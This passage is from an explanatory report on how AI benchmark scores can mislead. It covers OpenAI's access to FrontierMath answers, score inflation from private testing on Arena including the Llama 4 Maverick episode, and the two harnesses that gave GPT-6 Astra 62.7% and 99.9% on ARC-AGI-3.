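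Epoch also measured 11% for o3-mini at its high setting. Glazer had the model's written reasoning from the higher-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to question its own reasoning, find mistakes and backtrack. He did not know exactly how OpenAI got the higher scores, and listed tool use and a majority vote among several attempts as other possibilities. He was fairly sure that no customer could get that performance from the model.

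The harness is harder to assess, because OpenAI may have changed it and the amount of computing at the same time. Epoch's harness lets a model run Python code and submit an answer, but limits how much text the model can process. In November 2025 Epoch raised that limit tenfold, to 1 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), after newer models kept reaching it. A tighter limit could have held o3 back in April, though Epoch has not said how often it did.

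The 25.2% was therefore probably a real result, obtained under expensive conditions that customers could not reproduce. Chen's remark about computing settings was a clue only to viewers who knew that those settings could more than double the score. To its credit, OpenAI included the lower figure in its announcement, but its publicity centred on the higher one.

### Did OpenAI train on the answers?

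OpenAI could have used the problems to improve its models, and at first the only known barrier was a verbal agreement not to train on them. One contributing mathematician wrote online that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This denial covered more than the agreement did, because a lab can gain from a benchmark without training on it, for example by keeping whichever version of a model scores best.

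The scores give some reason to doubt that o3 had memorised the answers. Reciting a memorised number takes little computing, yet o3 scored 10% or less in the December set-up that used less computing. The scores don't rule out that training on similar problems helped o3 in subtler ways.

The holdout set allows a more direct test. If a model has trained on the answers OpenAI has, it should do better on those problems than on the ones Epoch holds back. FrontierMath now has four levels of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to those for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact split: OpenAI had all 290 private questions in Tiers 1 to 3 and the answers to 237 of them, and it had the questions and answers for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch had published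 the same Tier 4 split earlier, in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two reports give these scores:

| Model | Problems | OpenAI has the answers | Epoch withholds the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. Epoch concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result showed no evidence of over-fitting, which is when a model adapts to particular test questions and does worse on new ones. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had shown a similar pattern. It solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and five of them were among the 20 held back from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

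On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose answers OpenAI had than on the 53 held back. Epoch says this difference is not statistically significant. With so few problems held back, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant on a conventional test, so the test could miss a smaller advantage. The comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally hard. The Tier 4 results suggest that the problems held back may be easier, which could hide some benefit from having seen the others. Testing models from labs that had received neither group would show which one was harder.

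A holdout protects answers better than questions, because Epoch normally has to send the questions to a lab's servers to test the lab's model. But Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers to keep its data secure.

All three comparisons involve models that came after o3, so they can't show what happened in December 2024. They do make it less plausible that OpenAI had a deliberate policy of training on FrontierMath, because that would probably have given its models a visible advantage in at least one comparison.

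### Corrections and the 2026 scores

OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4. Epoch has said that OpenAI owns the problems it commissions, presumably including those in Tier 4. In later statements, Epoch has focused on who can see the problems. It still holds back some of the problems, but ownership gives OpenAI a say in whether other labs may ever receive them.

Epoch found errors in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026 while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. One had a faulty grading program, and the other had faulty wording. Only OpenAI models gained credit from the corrections. Epoch tried the reworded problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, so it did not simply favour its sponsor. But errors are easiest to find when a strong model disagrees with the official answer, so the models that Epoch examines most closely may gain the most from corrections.

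The errors turned out to be much more widespread. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it put the share with errors at 42% in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, two of which are public.

If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, so the errors could have lowered the scores of good models. Scores from before and after the corrections are also hard to compare. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4 came from the uncorrected version. The corrections also offer another way to check whether a model was trained on the answers, because a model that had memorised the old answers might repeat the wrong ones.

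OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" Tier 4 with 98%, and its table gives 97.6%. Two of the tier's 43 problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of them. Even someone who suspected that o3 had seen the answers would find it difficult to explain a score this high that way. Epoch held back 20 Tier 4 problems before the correction and removed seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 of the 20 remained. Astra missed at most one of those, and OpenAI has not seen them if Epoch has continued to hold them back.

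OpenAI changed the scores it printed for other models after the launch post went up. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 87.8% on Tier 4 in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day, which match 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41. The score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%.

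OpenAI told Forlini that scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 points, so small changes are expected. But Fable's score fell by nearly 10 points, which briefly doubled Astra's lead from four problems to eight. OpenAI reversed part of the change, and Astra led in every version of the table. A reader who saw only one version could not have known how uncertain the size of the lead was.

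Astra also ranks first on Epoch AI's broader mathematics index, where it set a record of 170 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI in math*. This supports the claim that Astra leads in mathematics, though it may not be fully separate evidence if the index includes FrontierMath.

### What earlier disclosure would have changed

If Epoch had named OpenAI in November 2024, readers would have known that the company announcing o3's record score also had the answers, and that they should wait for Epoch to run the test itself. Disclosure would not have changed the score or shown whether OpenAI trained on the answers. The contributors would have benefited more than readers, because they could have decided whether to work for OpenAI before they wrote the problems.

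Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to publish this information without waiting for complaints. Its FrontierMath pages now mention OpenAI's funding. When xAI paid Epoch and gave it computing credits to test Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch disclosed this next to the result, adding that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish whatever it found. It published a score of 2% on Tier 4, which is better evidence of its independence than a high score would have been. Epoch also reported that technical failures were partly responsible for the low score.

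Epoch has also changed what it offers labs. In January 2026 it introduced a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have not solved. It charges for access to the programs that check solutions, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* commits to giving everyone access on the same basis, with no exclusive deals. In September it announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that software can check. A sponsor could still influence which problems go into such a benchmark, but it could not get the solutions from Epoch in advance, because Epoch does not have them.

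## How does private testing push a model up a ranking?

Visitors to Arena's site write the questions and judge the replies, so there is no answer key for a lab to obtain. But a lab can improve its ranking by entering many unreleased versions of a model under code names, seeing their scores in private, and releasing the version that did best. That version's score is partly due to luck, and it is fairly easy to estimate how much.

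### From votes to points

Each vote on Arena compares two unnamed models, and a visitor may also declare a tie. Ranking the models by the share of votes they win would be unfair to any model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe it as common in sports and online gaming. It gives each AI model *i* a positive number, *π*ᵢ, for its strength. The chance that a voter prefers model *i* to model *j* is

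*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

Suppose Northmoor 3 has a strength of 3 and a rival has a strength of 2. Northmoor 3 should win 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60% of their battles. An older model with a strength of 1 should lose to the rival 67% of the time and to Northmoor 3 75% of the time. Arena estimates the strengths by finding the ones that best fit the votes. It can do this even if Northmoor 3 has never met the older model, as long as both have met the rival.

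Arena then converts the strengths into points, on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points, so Northmoor 3 leads its rival by about 70. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of battles, and one with a 10-point lead wins only about 51%.

The formula includes only the models' strength, so Arena has to correct for other influences on a vote. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the reply on the left had an advantage in these battles, and so did models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. The method also assumes that a model's votes are a fair sample of how it performs, which is not true when a lab publishes only its best result.

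### How much luck is worth

Any score based on a limited number of votes contains random error. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of *s* points, and Northmoor enters several versions that are exactly equally good. Some will score too high by chance and others too low, so if Northmoor publishes only the highest of *N* scores, that score will on average be too high by a multiple of *s*. The multiple grows slowly with *N*, from about 1.54 for 10 versions to about 2.0 for 27.

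The size of *s* depends on the number of votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company's published policy, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. A standard calculation puts *s* at about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000, if the opponents are of similar strength. The expected inflation is then:

| Versions tested | Multiple of *s* | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
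|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

If all 27 of Northmoor's versions have a true score of 1,400, the highest measured score among them would be about 1,422 on average. A rival that enters one model with a true score of 1,410 would usually rank below Northmoor's top version, even though voters slightly prefer the rival's model.

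The inflation from luck shrinks after Northmoor releases the winner, because visitors keep voting and their new votes played no part in choosing it. If Arena pools 1,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, the inflation falls from 22 points to about 7. But a lab advertises its rank at the launch, when the inflation is greatest.

In practice the versions also differ in quality. If these real differences have a standard deviation of 11 points too, the highest-scoring of 27 versions would look about 31 points better than the average one. About half of this lead would be luck, which new votes would remove, and the other half would be real. But the real half reflects what Arena's voters like, and a lab that entered only one version would have had to guess which one they would prefer.

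### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Singh and colleagues investigated how much private testing took place and who benefited. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena with those of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They disclosed this, and said they became suspicious when Arena seemed to show visitors one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. They had an interest in the result, but much of their evidence came from public vote records and the leaderboard's history, which others can check.

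The audit covered about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 model makers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private entries, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025, along with the models' replies about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for models that interpret images.

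Models sometimes misstate who made them, so these counts are estimates, but labs do test models privately before release. Arena said it had helped Meta with pre-release testing of Llama 4, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. LMArena's second-anniversary article, *Celebrating Community Impact*, reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

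Changes at the top of the ranking also suggested parallel testing. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a newer Google model was first again the next day. Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week, so it was probably testing several versions at once.

The researchers also tried the method themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both former candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

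Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Two identical models with that much uncertainty would differ by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap was ordinary luck. That was still enough to move the model several places in the ranking, and a lab with two entries could keep the better one. The 38-point gap between the different versions is more than luck would usually produce, so voters probably preferred one of them.

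A simulation in the same paper is less convincing, partly because the paper gives two inconsistent figures for it. In the summary, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, while the fuller description gives about 50 points for 20 versions. More versions should bring a larger gain, so the two figures can't both be right under the same assumptions. Even a 50-point gain would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27. Unless each version received very few votes, most of that variation must come from real differences between versions that the researchers assumed.

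### What a lab learns from the votes

Private entries also give a lab more data on what users ask for. The researchers estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google's received 19.2%. Proprietary models from all companies received 61.4% in total, while a group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%.

Labs with many private versions appeared in more battles, and Arena showed some public models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI could take part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three. A lab that runs its own model for Arena sees every request sent to that model, but if another company hosted the model, its maker could ask Arena for only 20% of the data.

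Past requests are useful because visitors repeat themselves, and about 7% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To see how much a lab could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data taken from Arena conversations (0%, 30% or 70%). They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

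The abstract's "up to 112%" is the relative increase in the model's win rate against one small opponent, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It doesn't mean that the model became twice as good or that its Arena score doubled. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and no humans voted. If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the increase would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, which is a huge gain.

The improvement was also narrow. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the version trained on no Arena data scored 66.5% and the version trained on the most scored 65.9%. OpenAI and Google have their own records of what users ask, so Arena's data would probably add less to their models than it did to this one. The experiment shows that a developer can train for Arena's audience, but it is only weak evidence of how much the largest labs gained by doing so.

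Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The makers of the other models did not know this had happened. Arena had dropped 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, so it treated the two groups more alike than the total suggests. Removals can still distort a ranking. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the mix of requests changed, changed the order of the other three.

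### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, praised the model's ratio of performance to cost, citing the 1,417 points that "an experimental chat version" scored on LMArena. That score put Meta second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon noticed that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had made available, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The announcement did use the word "experimental", but it combined that version's score with the price of the released model.

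Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could see what voters had liked. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said that Meta had not interpreted its rules as it expected a lab to, and that it was updating the rules.

Part of Maverick's appeal was the length and formatting of its replies. Arena has a setting that tries to discount these, and with it on, Maverick fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released model ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. Picking the best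 score from 27 versions might add 20 points by luck, or a few places, so a fall of 30 places must come mostly from the difference between the two models.

Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta executive, denying a rumour that the company had trained its models to do well on particular benchmarks while hiding their weaknesses. The denial is hard to reconcile with Arena's description of the chat version as optimised for human preference, which is what Arena measures. A lab might also make a chatbot pleasant for ordinary commercial reasons, but it would then normally release that version.

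Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and openly criticized Meta, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but his account fits what Meta had already disclosed about Arena. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites this episode and the FrontierMath deal as evidence that rich labs use benchmarks for their own ends. The case against Meta is stronger, because a senior insider admitted the manipulation, while nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the FrontierMath answers.

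### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted some of the researchers' recommendations and disputed most of their main claims. LMArena said that the researchers' simulation of the inflation had nothing to do with its real ranking and that the result depended on a variance they had chosen. It calculated that a lab that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that fresh votes would reduce the gain to zero. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena seems to be about right on the part of the gain that comes from luck.

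LMArena leaves real differences between versions out of its figure because it doesn't regard them as a distortion. It argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help labs find their best one. In a statement on X that The Decoder quoted, it said that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, that is "a positive thing". This is reasonable if a customer wants what Arena's voters want, but Maverick's chat version shows how much the model voters like can differ from the one a lab releases.

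LMArena also said that the researchers had left out the margins of error for the two identical copies, and that the margins overlap. The paper's later version includes them. Overlap is expected because the copies are identical, but a lab could still publish the higher score.

The dispute over favouritism is partly about what labs could have known about the testing policy. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any lab could submit as many versions as its system could handle. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the claim that LMArena shut smaller companies out. But LMArena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every lab to test multiple versions, which suggests that the old one had not made this clear. Cohere learned that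 other labs were testing multiple versions only by talking to the organisers.

LMArena said that open models had 40.9% of the ranking's battles, and that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper counts those separately as open-weight models, and its two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about which models to call open. LMArena said the sampling is uneven because it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. That is a sensible aim for a website, but the practice also gives the leading labs more data.

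LMArena objected to the 112% figure because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model that has trained on similar requests, so LMArena was right that the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the live site.

Arena's reply was weakest on hidden scores. Arena said its policy stops labs from simply reporting their highest score, because it publishes only the score of the model a lab releases. This answer disappointed Willison, since a lab can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. He added that the public could have learned from the unpublished results how well labs were doing at building useful models.

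### The rules in late 2026

LMArena first proposed that if a lab had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Under the rule it adopted in September 2025, it labels the score of any model that a lab tested anonymously as "preliminary" until "enough" new votes arrive, but doesn't say how many that is.

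Since July 2025 Arena has also limited how often a very common request can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It gives less weight to battles between models that appear often, which helps correct for uneven sampling but widens the margins of error. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks that those margins allow, so readers can see when a first place is close to a tie.

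As of late October 2026, Arena's policy still allows labs to test several versions of an unreleased model, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena shares the results privately with the lab, which may withdraw a version at any time. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score. At least 20% of battles must involve only public models, so unreleased ones could in theory appear in up to 80%.

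Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, though it did accept their request for a public list of retired models. The labs that benefit from private testing also buy evaluations from Arena, and Sacra warns in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that even the appearance of favouritism could damage trust in the ranking.

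The rules on swapping models are much stricter. A lab can get an Arena score for a model before its public release only if it confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model public within two weeks. If the released model differs, it is removed from the ranking until Arena can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* already contained these conditions in April 2026, but it also let a lab choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. The October text drops that permission. Under the current rules, Meta could not have kept a rank for an experimental Maverick that it never released.

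Arena could also remove the luck by counting only votes cast after a model's release. It can already recalculate a score from a chosen date, and did so in July 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its rankings, without giving a reason in the changelog. For now, the "preliminary" label shows that a lab tested the model in private, but not whether it tried two versions or 27. After 1,000 votes per version, luck adds about 6 points with two versions and about 22 with 27.

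## How can one model score 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

A lab can climb Arena's ranking by testing many versions of a model, but a single version can also get very different scores depending on the harness. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results on its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran both tests on the same games, and the main difference was how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

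### What the test asks

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid and has up to seven kinds of action, such as moving in four directions, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. The actions have different effects in different games, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize tests the labs' models on the semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the labs' servers.

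The score depends on how efficiently a player learns. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model loses points when it needs more actions than that. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

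### What the model remembers between moves

Before they act, models like Astra write out reasoning for themselves that customers normally don't see. After each move in a game, the harness sends the model the new grid, and the model reasons and moves again. The harness controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

In July, OpenAI said that ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and any brief notes it had written alongside them. Once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A full grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 40 screens.

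Suppose Northmoor 3 works out on its fifth move, after a lot of reasoning, that a blue block slides only while a door is open. The rule carries over to the sixth move only if the model wrote it down. If it wrote only "moved left", it has to work out the rule again from the record of its moves. By the sixtieth move, the record of the fifth may be gone, and the model may have to rediscover the rule by playing, which uses up actions and lowers its score.

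In the Provider Adapter harness, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation, so on the sixth move Northmoor 3 still has its full reasoning about the door. When the conversation grows too long, the lab's software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The model may lose the exact sequence of its moves, but a good summary will keep the rule. ARC Prize cannot read the preserved reasoning.

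### The scores and what they cost

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning a model does. The results on the semi-private games were as follows, with costs to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
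| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The 62.7% score was at maximum effort and the 99.9% score was at high effort. This explains little of the gap, because the lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above the highest in the Standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, probably because the model didn't have to repeat its earlier thinking. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

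The result with reasoning set to "none" is the strangest. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come mostly from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. In the Standard harness, "none" also scored twice as high as "low". This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize offers no explanation, and it runs each setting once, so chance may have played a part.

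TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the "none" result as evidence that the harness mattered more than reasoning effort. That holds for Astra, but the headline understates the model's contribution. With the same two features, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 38.3% on the public games. Astra also played better than most people. In the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

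All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded ARC Prize's own spending limit. Its testing policy caps semi-private runs at $10,000 each, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carries a note that it shows only systems below that amount. Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, or about $359,000 altogether at retail prices. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't explain the exception or identify who paid. Its policy allows it to accept free computing from labs, provided donors get no control over the tests. If ARC Prize stopped any earlier model's run at the cap, that model had a smaller budget than Astra, which makes their comparison slightly unfair.

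### The dispute in July

ARC Prize introduced the second score after an argument with OpenAI. In July 2026 it had scored Sol at 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), published on 24 July, then reported a verified score of 30.2% for Anthropic's new model, almost four times as high. Sol's result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers looked at Sol's attempts and concluded that much of the confusion came from the harness, which made the model work out each game afresh after every move.

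On 29 July OpenAI published its own test of Sol on the 25 public games. Sol scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. It also produced about a sixth as much text with those settings on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but noted that OpenAI had not used the official harness.

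The two figures aren't directly comparable. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the semi-private games in its own harness, and only at high effort because it had little time. OpenAI ran its own test of Sol, at maximum effort, on the public games, which anyone can study in advance. It's also unclear which set of games favours a model. ARC Prize says the public games are harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private ones, but Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Developers can tune their systems for public games, so ARC Prize doesn't regard public scores as a valid measure of progress. Such tuning might explain Sol's scores, though with only 25 games they might also be due to chance.

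OpenAI's test was good evidence that the set-up had held Sol back, but it couldn't show that Sol was a better player than Opus 5. The two settings raised Sol's public score by 25 points, to 2.9 times what it had been. If they also multiplied its semi-private score by 2.9, Sol would reach about 22% and remain behind Opus 5. If they added 25 points instead, it would reach about 33% and move ahead. Opus 5 might also have done better with different software. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took it from 30.2% to clearing every level.

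OpenAI made a similar comparison when it launched Astra. A table in the launch post listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%, and much of the press repeated the contrast. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that it had run Astra in its own harness with two settings changed, and said the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted OpenAI as estimating in the post that Sol would score about 30% in the same harness, but a copy of the post from 5 September doesn't contain that line. The fairest comparison for Opus 5 is with Astra's 54.8% in the Standard harness at the same effort level, which reduces Astra's lead from about 70 points to about 25.

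### What counts as a fair setting

In his reply to OpenAI's July post, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a lab did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to every customer of its programming interface (API). He admitted that using different settings for different labs creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost.

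There are good reasons to exclude harnesses made for the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-designed harness scored 97.1% on a game it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. *ARC-AGI Arcade*, from the software vendor Agno, reports 100% on the public games, but those runs reused what the system had learned in earlier runs. Neither high score is much evidence of how a model would handle a new game.

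OpenAI's two settings are on the permitted side of Chollet's line. They contain nothing about the games, and OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and Codex. The requirement that every customer can use a setting is easy to check, but it is harder to know why a lab developed a feature. A lab could improve its general memory software with a particular benchmark in mind.

Sources disagree about whether the adapter is OpenAI's alone. Buntz (2026) calls it "custom" in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and Willison calls it OpenAI's custom harness. TNW says that any developer can use its features. ARC Prize's and OpenAI's own documents mostly support TNW. ARC Prize defines the adapter by the memory features that a provider has designed for its own model, such as retained reasoning and compaction, and OpenAI recommends both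 settings to everyone who builds on its API. Rivals such as Anthropic could not run their models on OpenAI's settings, but ARC Prize's definition allows them to test with whatever equivalents they offer.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every lab's model the same minimal interface. If each model runs with its maker's own software, a higher score may come from a better model or better software, and ARC Prize can't separate the two. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize has published the test software, and its *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* lists ready-made configurations for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so outsiders can repeat the tests on the public games.

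A common harness can still favour some models over others. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. A model trained to write down everything important would do better in the Standard harness without necessarily being more capable. There was also a dispute in July over whether ARC Prize had reached Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had, which would have made the harness less neutral than it looked.

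The common harness has also changed over time. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it reworded its standard instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, according to ARC Prize posts copied in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The change was reasonable, but the earlier models had received a weaker hint to keep notes, and how well a model does this matters a great deal in this harness.

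OpenAI's main argument for the adapter is that customers use something close to it. This is true of people who use ChatGPT or Codex, and of developers who follow OpenAI's advice. It is less true of a company whose own software works with several labs' models, because that software may discard the reasoning, as the Standard harness does. For that company, 62.7% may be the more relevant score, though a puzzle game may be a poor guide to how well a model will do the company's work.

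The comparison with people also partly supports using the adapter. ARC Prize says in its policy that it tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. Its human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made their last move. A model in the Standard harness can take notes but loses its reasons for that move, which is an odd handicap to impose on only one side.

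ARC Prize does treat some extra help as unfair to the human players. It also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize described these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools.

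ARC Prize has decided to publish the results of both harnesses, each clearly labelled. This is sensible because the Standard score is more useful for comparing labs, and the adapter score for judging what a model can do with its maker's software. It works only if people who quote a score also quote its label.

### Coding tests and time horizons

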